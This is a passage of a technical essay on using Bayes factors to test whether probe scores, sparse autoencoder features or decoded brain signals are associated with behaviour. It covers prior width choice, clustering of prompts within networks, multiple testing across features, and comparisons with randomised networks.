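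A related result is named after Dennis Lindley, who published it in 1957, although *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that Harold Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939. If the p-value stays at 0.043 and the prior at τ = 0.3, the Bayes factor comes to support the null more and more strongly as the number of networks grows, even though the p-value still counts against it. With 103 networks, BF10 is 2.0. BF01 is 1.2 with about 1,000 networks, 3.9 with 10,000 and 38 with a million.

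This happens because a fixed p-value corresponds to a smaller correlation as the number of networks grows. In a million networks, p = 0.043 means a correlation of about 0.002. That result is unlikely if the true correlation is zero, but it is much less likely under an alternative with typical correlations of around 0.3, so the Bayes factor favours zero. The p-value doesn't take into account how likely the result is under the alternative. Someone who thought from the start that the true correlation might be about 0.002 should have used a far narrower prior, and would then have found no conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor.

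Lovric describes a clinical trial with 5,000 participants and a p-value of exactly 0.05, where BF01 is 7.3 with a prior width of 0.707 and 0.62 with a width of 0.05. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less suitable as default measures of evidence than their supporters have argued. That seems fair for large studies. In smaller ones, it often matters less that the prior width can change which hypothesis is favored. Lovric's main example has 50 observations and BF01 values of 0.83 and 1.47, which fall on opposite sides of 1 but are both too close to it to be convincing evidence for either hypothesis.

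### Which widths are defensible for a correlation

A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, which limits how wide a sensible prior can be. At τ = 3, the alternative gives a 62 per cent probability to correlations beyond ±0.9. Nobody expects a probe score and a behaviour rate to correlate that strongly, so the BF10 of 0.26 compares the null with an implausible alternative.

The less obvious problem is that when ζ is converted back into a correlation, the prior dips at zero and peaks on either side if τ is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. At τ = 1 the peaks are at about ±0.96, so under the alternative a nearly perfect correlation is more plausible than a weak one. *Bayes factor testing of equality and order constraints on measures of association* (2018) makes the same criticism of a test that Wetzels and Wagenmakers proposed in 2012, and argues that such a prior overstates the evidence for the null.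 It recommends a flat prior on the correlation instead, as does *BFpack*, a software package by Mulder, Gu and colleagues (2019).

The flat prior acts much like τ = 0.8 here and gives a BF10 of about 0.93. It is a tolerable default, though it assigns half its probability to correlations beyond ±0.5. A range for τ from 0.1 to 0.7 seems easier to defend. The lower end suits correlations like those in large brain studies, and the upper end allows for strong ones like the 0.68 that Hsu and colleagues reported. BF10 stays between 1.05 and 2.3 over that range, so a correlation of 0.20 across 103 networks is weak evidence at best under every reasonable width.

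### What counts as one observation

The standard error of 0.1 assumes 103 independent networks. If there were only 20 networks, each with one representation score and each answering 500 prompts, the 10,000 answers would not be n = 10,000 independent observations, because a network that is accurate on some prompts tends to be accurate on others.

The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, networks). Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated it for 112 characteristics of patients in 73 medical practices. The median was 0.0185 but the highest was 0.288, so the correlation needs to be measured for each behaviour.

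If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.1, the variance of the estimate is larger than the standard formula assumes by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.1 = 50.9

The 10,000 answers therefore carry about as much information as 10,000/50.9 ≈ 196 independent ones. Adding prompts would barely help, because 20 networks can never give more information than 20/0.1 = 200 independent answers. Spreading the same 10,000 answers over 40 networks would raise the equivalent number of independent answers to about 386.

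This calculation applies when the representation score is constant within a network. The more general formula in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) multiplies the intra-cluster correlation of the outcome by that of the predictor. If the representation score varied from prompt to prompt, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, the design effect would fall to about 11. *A Practitioner's Guide* also cites an economics example with 18,946 people in 49 US states, where the errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032. For a variable measured once per state, the correct standard errors were still 3.7 times the usual ones.

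Treating answers from the same network as independent can greatly inflate the Bayes factor for an association. Suppose the representation score correlates with the 10,000 individual answers at 0.05. Treating them as independent, with τ = 0.3, gives a BF10 of about 9,000. Enlarging the standard error by the design effect gives a BF01 of 3.4, which favours the null. Averaging the answers so that each network contributes one rate removes most of the noise from individual answers and raises the correlation to about 0.16. With n = 20, BF01 is then 1.4.

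The last two figures differ because τ = 0.3 means different things for single answers and for averages. A correlation of 0.3 would be very strong with a single noisy answer but moderate with an average over 500 answers. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* (van Doorn, Aust and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same problem. Averaging changes standardised effects, so the prior has to change with it.

A multilevel model avoids the need to choose between ignoring the clusters and averaging over them. If p_ij is the probability that network i answers prompt j correctly, and x_i is the network's representation score, the model is

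log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = α + βx_i + u_i + v_j

Here u_i is the network's general tendency to answer correctly and v_j is the ease of the prompt. Each comes from a normal distribution whose variance the model estimates from the data. The estimate for a network with few answers also draws on the other networks' data, which statisticians call partial pooling. The Bayes factor compares this model with one in which β is zero.

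In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend multilevel models for AI evaluations and warn that models without the levels overestimate effects and give overconfident results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that ignoring the hierarchical structure led to biased estimates of performance. On a benchmark of AI agents, multilevel Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates. These models require more assumptions, as NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its comparison of the methods, although researchers can check some of them against the data.

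One of those assumptions is about how the association differs between networks. If the representation score varies between prompts, it might be associated with correct answers in some networks and with wrong answers in others. The null could then mean either that no network has an association or that the associations average out to zero. Strong evidence against the first null may only show that at least one network has an association. Van Doorn and colleagues asked experts about choices of this kind and received seven commentaries, which often disagreed strongly. Van Doorn and colleagues themselves think a test of the average is relevant when the question is about a population, as it is for a claim about networks in general. In one of the commentaries, Veríssimo showed that leaving out variation between participants can make a Bayes factor overstate the evidence.

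Prompts can also form clusters within a single network. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, grouped prompts that had the same task, answer and length. Without these groups, differences between them would have accounted for most of the typical relationship between a feature and the model's output. A feature that only differs between questions about Turkey and questions about Spain would then appear correlated with how confidently the model answers.

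### Objections to Bayes factors, and the replies

Many critics object that a default test can favour the null while moderate effects remain possible. Suppose the 103 networks had shown a correlation of 0.10. At τ = 1, BF01 is 6.1, which counts as moderate evidence for the null but does not mean that any correlation must be tiny. The 95 per cent credible interval extends to 0.29, and the data fit a true correlation of 0.2 as well as they fit zero.

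One reply is to use an informed prior, which puts its probability on correlations of the size someone expects. At τ = 0.3 the same data give a BF01 of 2.0, and at τ = 0.1 they give 1.1. Specialists disagree about how practical this is. Mulder and colleagues advise against arbitrary priors in testing, and they built their software around defaults because they consider accurate informed priors very hard to specify. Singmann and others, in a commentary that van Doorn and colleagues discuss, question whether default recommendations are useful at all. Van Doorn and colleagues reply that a complete ban on defaults would also rule out the t-test.

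A sensitivity plot shows the Bayes factor for every prior width τ in a plausible range, so readers who disagree about the width can each look up the one they find reasonable. For the original correlation of 0.20, the Bayes factor starts at 1 when τ is close to zero, rises to 2.3 at τ = 0.18, falls back to 1 at τ = 0.75 and then decreases roughly in proportion to 1/τ. The plot is only useful if the author also says which widths are plausible, because a wide enough prior will always bring the Bayes factor below 1.

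Another objection is that a correlation is hardly ever exactly zero, especially in trained networks, where almost any two measurements share some influence, such as model size. This matters little in a small study, because when the standard error is 0.1, a true correlation of 0.02 produces nearly the same data as a true correlation of zero. The point null is then a good approximation to "very small", but the approximation fails in a large study. With 100,000 independent observations and τ = 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.02 gives a BF10 of about 5 million, which is overwhelming evidence for an association that may have no practical importance.

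An interval null avoids the objection about exact zeros by treating every correlation between, say, −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible. However, the Bayes factor still depends on the prior's width. For the correlation of 0.20 in 103 networks, it favours a correlation outside that interval by 1.5 to 1 at τ = 0.3, but favours the interval by 6.5 to 1 at τ = 3.

An equivalence test does not require an effect-size prior. The researcher may conclude that the correlation is negligible if the data reject both a correlation of 0.1 or more and a correlation of −0.1 or less, each at the 5 per cent level. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would pass this test only with about 270 networks or more. Choosing the limit of 0.1 also requires judgement, but about which associations matter, which many researchers will find easier to discuss than the width of a prior.

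Researchers can also word their conclusions to allow for small effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people texts that described AI systems in either human or neutral terms. They report Bayes factor evidence that the wording had no immediate effect on readers' views, or at most a small one. Another 97 people read warnings about the dangers of AI, and their views did shift, which shows that the questionnaire could detect a change. An interpretability study could similarly include a representation already known to be associated with the behaviour.

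People also misread the Bayes factor as the odds that a hypothesis is true or as the size of the effect. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* traces some of the confusion to textbooks, which introduce the Bayes factor as the part that updates the prior odds. This suggests that only the prior odds are subjective, but the Bayes factor also depends on the effect-size prior. Reporting the effect-size prior, the credible interval and the assumed prior odds next to each Bayes factor would prevent most of these mistakes.

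Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, argue that acting on a Bayes factor also requires a utility function, which states how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, missing a real association between a probe and deceptive answers might be far worse than following up a false one. It is therefore also a mistake to treat a threshold such as 10 as a rule for action.

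Schad and colleagues also recommend checking the method on simulated data, because software can only approximate the Bayes factor for complicated models. In simulation-based calibration, the researcher picks one of the two hypotheses at random according to the prior odds, generates data from it, and calculates the posterior probability of each hypothesis. If a hypothesis's average posterior probability over many repetitions doesn't equal its prior probability, the calculation is wrong.

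Simulation can also show in advance how informative a study is likely to be, but for the 103 networks the formula gives the answer directly. At τ = 0.3, BF10 reaches 3 when the observed correlation is beyond ±0.22, and BF01 reaches 3 when it is within ±0.034. If there is no true correlation, 27 per cent of such studies would provide at least moderate evidence for the null, and 2.5 per cent would wrongly provide it for an association. If the true correlation is 0.2, 42 per cent would provide at least moderate evidence for an association, and 4 per cent would wrongly provide it for the null. More than half of the studies would be inconclusive in either case.

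### Where an effect-size prior could come from

Schad and colleagues suggest basing priors on earlier data, meta-analyses and theory. Brain researchers have large surveys that show how strong a typical correlation is. Nothing comparable seems to exist yet for correlations across trained networks, so interpretability researchers would have to estimate this from smaller sources.

An earlier study of the same association can supply a replication prior, but a first estimate from few networks is unreliable. Suppose someone used the correlation of 0.68 in 14 variants as the prior for this example, even though the variants are related and the measurements differ. The correlation of 0.20 in 103 networks would then give a BF01 of 2.8, which would count against the association mainly because 0.20 is smaller than 0.68.

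A better source for τ might be a set of similar associations. Researchers could measure 50 behaviours and the matching probe scores in one group of networks, and estimate τ from the spread of the 50 correlations after subtracting the part due to sampling error. They could then use that estimate as the prior width for new behaviours in new networks.

Theory can at least set an upper limit on the correlation. A behaviour rate based on few prompts is noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1 and ten prompts per network, only about 53 per cent of the variance in the measured rates reflects real differences between networks. Even a perfect association would then produce a correlation of about 0.73, so a prior for that study should give little weight to higher values. With 500 prompts per network, the limit is 0.99.

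### Searching thousands of features

The example assumes that the researcher chose one representation score in advance, but interpretability researchers often search for one. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of many thousands. As Guo and colleagues describe, they then rank the features by how closely each one varies with some behaviour.

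Suppose none of the 32,768 features in a search is associated with the behaviour. With 103 independent inputs and τ = 0.3, about 830 of them would still reach a BF10 of 3, and about 180 would reach 10. Scott and Berger (2010) explain in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* that the Bayes factor for one feature stays the same however many others a researcher tests, so the correction for multiple testing has to come from the prior odds.

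Giving every feature a prior probability of one half means expecting half of all features to be associated with the behaviour. Scott and Berger recommend estimating the share of real associations along with the other unknowns. If only a few of many candidates show a signal, the estimated share falls, and each candidate's prior odds fall with it. With a flat prior on the share, the prior odds against adding the first candidate are 30 to 1 when there are 30 candidates and 60 to 1 when there are 60.

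They tested this on simulated data with 10 real effects and up to 90 irrelevant variables. With all 90 included, equal prior probabilities led to 10 false positives, while the estimated share led to none. But the correction also lowered the posterior probability of one medium-sized real effect, from 96 per cent with a single irrelevant variable to 22 per cent with 90. Womack and Taylor-Rodríguez (2026), in *Bayesian Multiplicity Correction in the Probabilistic Forward Stepwise Framework*, compare several priors of this kind and argue that many of the recommended ones still expect too many real effects.

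Prior odds can be very low in genetics. *Resolving conflicts between statistical methods by probability combination* (2011) cites a large consortium's guess that a given genetic marker has a prior probability of between one in a million and one in ten thousand of being associated with a trait.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives a rough figure for features in language models. Enkhbayar tested which of the 512 most active features, out of 32,768 in the small model Pythia-70M, were related to whether a film review was positive or negative. The method gives each feature an artificial decoy, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. It then selects features that are more strongly related to the reviews than their decoys are, by a margin large enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10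 per cent. It selected 129 of the 512, or about 25 per cent.

That share would give prior odds of 1 to 3, but they are hard to transfer. Enkhbayar related the features to the labels of the reviews, not to the model's behaviour, so the result concerns only what the features represent. Describing the remaining 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlation, as Enkhbayar does, also goes too far, because a feature can miss the cut-off for lack of evidence. The 32,256 less active features weren't tested and may well have a lower rate.

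The choice of prior probability makes a large difference when the result is weak. If the association has a prior probability of 25 per cent, a BF10 of 2 raises it to 40 per cent. If the prior probability is 0.01 per cent, the same BF10 raises it to 0.02 per cent.

Testing the selected features on new inputs avoids part of the problem. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and took their measurements on 1,755 others. The first set then provides the prior odds for the second, and the search does not inflate the correlations in the second set.

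Low prior odds are also easier to overcome when data are quick to collect, because the Bayes factor for a real association grows exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose the observed correlation stays at 0.20 and τ at 0.3. Reaching posterior odds of 10 to 1 takes about 200 independent observations starting from even odds, and about 735 starting from odds of 1 to 32,767, as if a single feature in the whole autoencoder were associated with the behaviour. Collecting the extra 500 or more observations means running more prompts in a study of one network, but training more networks in a comparison between networks.

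## Decoders in brain recordings and probes in language models

Neuroscientists train classifiers called decoders to predict what someone is seeing or doing from a recording of their brain activity. Decoders are closely equivalent to probes. Some neuroscientists use Bayes factors to test whether a decoder performs above chance, and language researchers have applied similar mathematics to probes. In both fields, the classifier usually predicts a label supplied by the researchers, such as the colour of a shape or the tense of a verb, so researchers need a separate test of whether the decoded information is associated with behaviour.

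### Decoding colour from brain recordings

*An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding* (Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 18 people viewing red and green shapes. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The paper's advice also covers electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

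Each person saw 1,600 shapes, one at a time, for a tenth of a second each. For every time point from 100 milliseconds before a shape appeared to 800 milliseconds after, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of the trials and tested it on the rest. Half the shapes were red, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

This gives one accuracy per person at each time point. A Bayesian t-test then compares the average accuracy across people with 50 per cent. The effect size, δ, is the average accuracy minus 50 per cent, divided by the standard deviation between people. Under the null hypothesis, δ is zero. For the alternative, Teichmann and colleagues recommend a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls slowly enough to allow for very large effects. They set its width to 0.707 and exclude values of δ below 0.5.

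They tried prior widths of 0.707, 1 and 1.414, and the Bayes factors hardly changed, probably because the effect quickly rose above δ = 2 once the shape appeared. But this was a mild test, since the widest prior was only twice as wide as the narrowest.

The lower bound mattered much more. When the average accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, the Bayes factor reduces to the average of exp(−nδ²/2) over the prior, where n is the number of people. For 18 people and a width of 0.707, this gives:

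| Smallest effect the alternative allows | BF01 when accuracy is exactly at chance |
|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 4.1 |
| δ = 0.2 | 9.6 |
| δ = 0.5 | 113 |
| δ = 0.8 | about 6,200 |

Moving the lower bound from 0 to 0.5 changes the evidence for the null from moderate to extreme. With the lower bound at 0.5, doubling the width only raises BF01 from 113 to about 204.

Teichmann and colleagues justify the bound using data from before the shape appears, when there is no colour to decode. Across a selection of their earlier studies, the largest effect size in that period averaged 0.39, compared with 1.91 afterwards. They conclude that chance performance in practice differs from the theoretical 50 per cent. However, sampling error alone could produce an average like 0.39. With 18 people, an estimate of δ has a standard error of about 0.24, so the largest of 20 independent estimates would average about 0.44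 even if the true effect were always zero. A Bayes factor already allows for sampling error, so the effect sizes from this period are a weak reason to change the prior.

They also report that simulations without a lower bound almost never gave evidence for the null, even when there was no true effect. That seems too pessimistic, because the formula gives a BF01 of 5.1 for 30 people and 9.0 for 100 when accuracy is exactly at chance. The one-sided tests that Keysers and colleagues simulated also often favoured the null with only 20 observations.

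The bound is easier to defend as a decision about which effects are large enough to matter. A BF01 of 113 then favours zero over an effect of at least half a standard deviation, but provides little evidence about smaller effects. In a large sample, even a true effect below about 0.25 would produce evidence for the null, because it is closer to zero than to 0.5.

The number of trials per person mattered as well as the number of people. With 160 trials each, even all 18 participants provided insufficient evidence at the time point when decoding was best. Teichmann and colleagues gave an example of a stopping rule that required a Bayes factor above 6 or below 1/6 at 80 per cent of the time points. Data from nine people with 1,600 trials each would have met it, as would data from 18 people with 400 trials each. A comparison between networks involves the same trade-off between the number of networks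 and the number of prompts.

### Model evidence for probes

A trained network has no pre-stimulus period to serve as a baseline, so researchers have to construct one. One option is to replace the network's activations with random numbers. However, some probing studies had found that random representations did as well as trained ones. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) call this result nonsensical. They attribute it to overfitting, where a flexible probe memorises its training examples, and propose the model evidence as a remedy.

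They treat a representation and a probe as a single model that takes in text and predicts a label. The evidence for that model is

p(π | τ, R, P) = ∫ p(π | f) p(f | h, P) df

Here τ is the text and π is the set of correct labels, such as the tense of each verb. R is the representation, and h contains its activations for the text. P specifies the kind of probe and the prior on its weights, and f stands for the outputs of one possible probe. The evidence is the probability of the correct labels, averaged over the probes that the prior allows.

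This score is again the marginal likelihood, so a very flexible family of probes lowers it, much as a very wide effect-size prior does. A representation therefore scores well only if fairly simple probes can predict the labels from it.

The difference between two log evidences is the logarithm of a Bayes factor:

log BF₁₂ = log p(π | τ, R₁, P₁) − log p(π | τ, R₂, P₂)

Immer and colleagues plot the log evidence per example, so the log Bayes factor is the difference between two representations' values multiplied by the number of examples. A difference of 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.7 with 100 examples and about 22,000 with 1,000. This assumes that the examples are independent, which is doubtful for words from the same sentence. In an appendix, they convert the Bayes factor into posterior odds by giving both models the same prior probability.

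They applied the method to 28 tasks. Twenty-four covered words or pairs of words in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese, with labels such as part of speech, tense, number and case. The other four used English sentences, for example to decide whether one statement follows from another. For the word tasks they compared four representations:

- BERT, a language model whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it.
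- fastText, which builds a fixed vector for each word from fragments of its spelling.
- A random vector for each word in the vocabulary, which identifies the word but contains nothing else.
- A fresh random vector for every example, which contains no information at all.

Random representations never beat the trained ones. FastText, an older and simpler model than BERT, beat it on tense and on every Turkish word task. Turkish builds words from long chains of suffixes, and Immer and colleagues think fastText's use of word fragments suits it. BERT did better on case in the other languages and on grammatical relations between words in every language.

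Among the language models compared, T5 had the highest evidence on all four sentence tasks. Counting only wins would hide that the differences were small on three of these tasks, and that on two of them no model did much better than random vectors.

### A prior chosen to fit the labels

To get these results, Immer and colleagues chose the prior separately for each representation instead of fixing it in advance. They picked the number of layers in the probe and the strength of its weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, to give the highest evidence. They argue that this is fair because each representation gets the probe that suits it best and no one has to defend a single arbitrary choice.

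In a test for an association, a researcher who always picks the prior width most favourable to the alternative can never find evidence for the null. For the correlation of 0.20 across 103 networks, that width gave a BF10 of 2.3. If the observed correlation had been zero, the most favourable width would also have been zero, so the alternative would have been identical to the null and the Bayes factor exactly 1.

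The comparison with random vectors has a similar problem. With strong enough weight decay, the probe ignores the representation and always predicts the most common label. A probe on any representation can match that performance, and one given a fresh random vector for each example can do better only by luck. Random vectors were therefore almost certain never to win. The result shows that the method avoids the embarrassing mistake of preferring random vectors, but it provides little information about BERT. A network with random weights is a harder baseline to beat, because its activations still depend on the text.

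The comparison between BERT and fastText is more informative, since neither can simply be reproduced from the other and both are evaluated at their best settings. Averaging the evidence over the settings, instead of taking the maximum, would turn it into a test with a fixed prior. With K settings that are equally plausible beforehand, the average is at least 1/K of the maximum. Tuning over ten settings can therefore inflate a representation's evidence by a factor of ten at most, which matters for a Bayes factor of 5 but not for one of a million. Immer and colleagues tune continuous settings, so this limit does not apply, but the inflation should be modest when they tune only a few. It could be much larger in one of their additional analyses, which tunes a separate setting for every weight.

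The evidence is also approximate, because the integral has no exact solution for these probes. Immer and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which centres a bell-shaped curve on the best-fitting weights. Simulations like those Schad and colleagues recommend could show how accurate the approximation is.

### Information that a network encodes without using

Even strong evidence that activations predict a label does not show that the network uses that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of networks on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

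Probes recovered tense about equally well after both kinds of training. In a simple network that adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.2 per cent after past-tense training and 82.4 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from word vectors taken from an earlier system. When the network started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but the two kinds of training still gave similar results.

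They then used an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The added letter didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this information.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property that its task does not require. They do not show that the property has no effect on the network's answers, because the network could still respond to tense by accident when tense varies.

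Amnesic probing is a more direct test, because it removes the information and measures how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

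| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
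| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but removing that information did not harm word prediction at all. Removing coarse parts of speech harmed prediction far more than removing random directions. The comparison for grammatical relations is less informative, because the method removed 738 directions and the random control was nearly as harmful.

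One reason for caution is that BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which makes the task much easier. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 and 56.2, slightly more than the random control did. So a finding that information is "unused" applies only to the layer and output tested.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy is not correlated with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation across the six properties was about 0.09 (they print it as 8.5), with p = 0.87. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no correlation. Under the flat prior from the earlier examples, even a correlation of exactly zero would give a BF01 of only about 2. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their main point, because one clear case is enough to show that a property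 can be easy to decode but unimportant for an output.

### A test on the network's own output

To test for an association with behaviour, the outcome has to be the network's output. Suppose again that a language model judges statements and a probe gives each statement a truth score. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers "true" to statement i, xᵢ whatever is already known about the statement, such as whether it is in fact true, and sᵢ the probe's score. The two hypotheses are

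H0: log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = α + γxᵢ

H1: log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = α + γxᵢ + βsᵢ

The Bayes factor compares how well each hypothesis predicted the model's answers. The effect-size prior goes on β, while α and γ have the same priors under both hypotheses. If the data come from several networks, both hypotheses also need the multilevel terms from the previous section.

Including the known properties can reverse the result. Take 1,000 statements, half of them true. Suppose the model and the probe each answer "true" to 80 per cent of the true statements and 20 per cent of the false ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their judgements then correlate at 0.36 because both tend to be right. With the approximate formula from the previous section and τ = 0.3, ignoring the truth of the statements gives a BF10 of roughly 10²⁹ in favour of an association. When both hypotheses include the truth of each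 statement, the remaining correlation is zero and the BF01 is about 9.5, which favours no further association.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in the opposite direction, testing whether a model's output helps to predict a human label rather than whether the activations help to predict the output, as in the test above. It reports that adding a language model's own probability for a sentence to a probe did little to improve the probe's predictions of whether the sentence was grammatical. It also reports that the probe's scores correlated only moderately with the model's probabilities, so a grammatical probe score is a poor substitute for measuring the model's behaviour.

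Researchers need to fix the score before the test. Unlike brain recordings, a network's last-layer activations fully determine its output, so some function of them always predicts the output perfectly. An unrestricted search over probes will therefore eventually find an association. This makes the null hypothesis interesting only for a particular score, such as one that should measure truth.

This does not rule out probes trained on the network's behaviour. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a hint influenced a model's answer. The training labels came from comparing the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint, so no one had to label the examples by hand. A Bayes factor could test such a probe's scores on inputs not used in training.

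A BF01 that favours no association also applies only to the score tested. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained probes to predict the numbers that Llama-2 would output when continuing a series. A probe designed for numbers of different magnitudes had an average squared error of 0.015 when predicting the model's most likely output, compared with 0.026 for the better of two standard probes. The probes used the same activations, so the larger error came from the probe. A weak association may likewise be due to a badly chosen score.

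### Recent studies of activations and outputs

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports a Bayes factor for an association between a network's activations and its outputs, though a few recent studies contain parts of such a test.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used Bayes factors to study how GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia represent numbers during two-digit addition and multiplication. For each quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, they compared several shapes that the activations might form, including a circle and a helix. They accepted a shape only if its log evidence exceeded that of a smooth curve by at least 5, a Bayes factor of about 150.

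Like Immer and colleagues, they chose the prior variance that maximised the evidence. But to get their highest grade, a shape also had to beat the other shapes at three fixed variances (0.1, 1 and 10). Other probing studies could easily copy this safeguard.

Kumar and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the relationship between activations and numbers in the problem. To test whether the model's answer depended on a shape, they removed the directions the shape occupied and measured the change in the score of the correct answer. They judged this change against a threshold set relative to the effect of removing random directions, not with a Bayes factor. Of 1,330 cases with an accepted shape, only about 42 per cent met the threshold.

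The Bayes factors were often enormous. For the most clearly identified shapes of the main quantities, the median difference in log evidence was 10,866, far beyond any conventional scale. A figure this large mostly reflects the thousands of problems and many activation coordinates, and doesn't measure how much the shape matters for the answer. A case below the threshold isn't evidence of no effect, and many of the cases came from early layers where removal changed very little.

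Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used an analysis closer to the regression described above, but with p-values. Their models chose which of three flights to recommend to a user, whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's actual choices. Probes estimated each model's beliefs about the user and the probability it gave each flight.

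The researchers then tested whether errors in the decoded quantities predicted errors in the model's actual probabilities. Errors in the decoded probabilities did (p < 0.0001), but errors in the decoded beliefs did not (p > 0.5). A Bayes factor would have made the second result easier to interpret.

Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this result does not show that beliefs are irrelevant. When they altered the activations to insert a different belief, the model trained on the ideal assistant usually changed its recommendation when it should have and kept it otherwise, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Inserting a random vector of the same size changed almost nothing. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the regression as evidence of absence, at least for this model.

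The model trained on actual choices scored 0.52 on the same test, close to chance, although its activations contained information about the user. When the researchers put its decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula, the formula's recommendation matched the ideal one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model's own recommendations. The model therefore seems to encode more about the user than it uses. The researchers suggest that it does not use its encoded beliefs, but that may be too strong, because inserting beliefs from the other model raised its score to 0.61.

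*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) also uses likelihood ratios. It divides the probability of a set of activations under one hypothesis by its probability under another, and uses the logarithm of this ratio to help predict whether an individual answer from the model is correct. This does not test whether activations and outputs are associated in general.

The closest match in statistical design comes from research on human readers. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) uses a language model's representations to score how closely words are related in meaning. It then fits regressions and calculates Bayes factors, with several prior widths, for the score's effect on people's reading times and on the N400, a brain response to words. Replacing the human measurements with the language model's own outputs would provide the missing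 test of whether its representations are associated with its behaviour.

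## Trained networks compared with randomised ones

A probe can predict a property better than chance even if the network learned nothing about it in training. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis on a network that cannot have learned the property, such as one with random weights. Neuroscientists did a well-known check of this kind by running a brain-imaging analysis on a dead fish.

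In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared the signal in each of 8,064 voxels during the photographs with that during rest. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

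About 8 of the 8,064 voxels should pass at p < 0.001 by chance alone. The analysis also smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels tended to pass together and false positives could look like an active region. In a later paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 brain-imaging studies they counted from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had made the same mistake of not correcting for multiple tests.

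A random network, like the dead salmon, cannot have learned the task. But a probe's success on a random network usually isn't a fluke. Probes succeed on one random network after another, whereas another scan of the salmon would probably show activity in different voxels or none. Correcting for multiple tests therefore doesn't remove the random network's result, as it does the salmon's.

### A test against random networks

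Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose testing interpretability findings against computational nulls, which are deliberately altered networks that go through the same analysis as the real one. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for B altered ones. Then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

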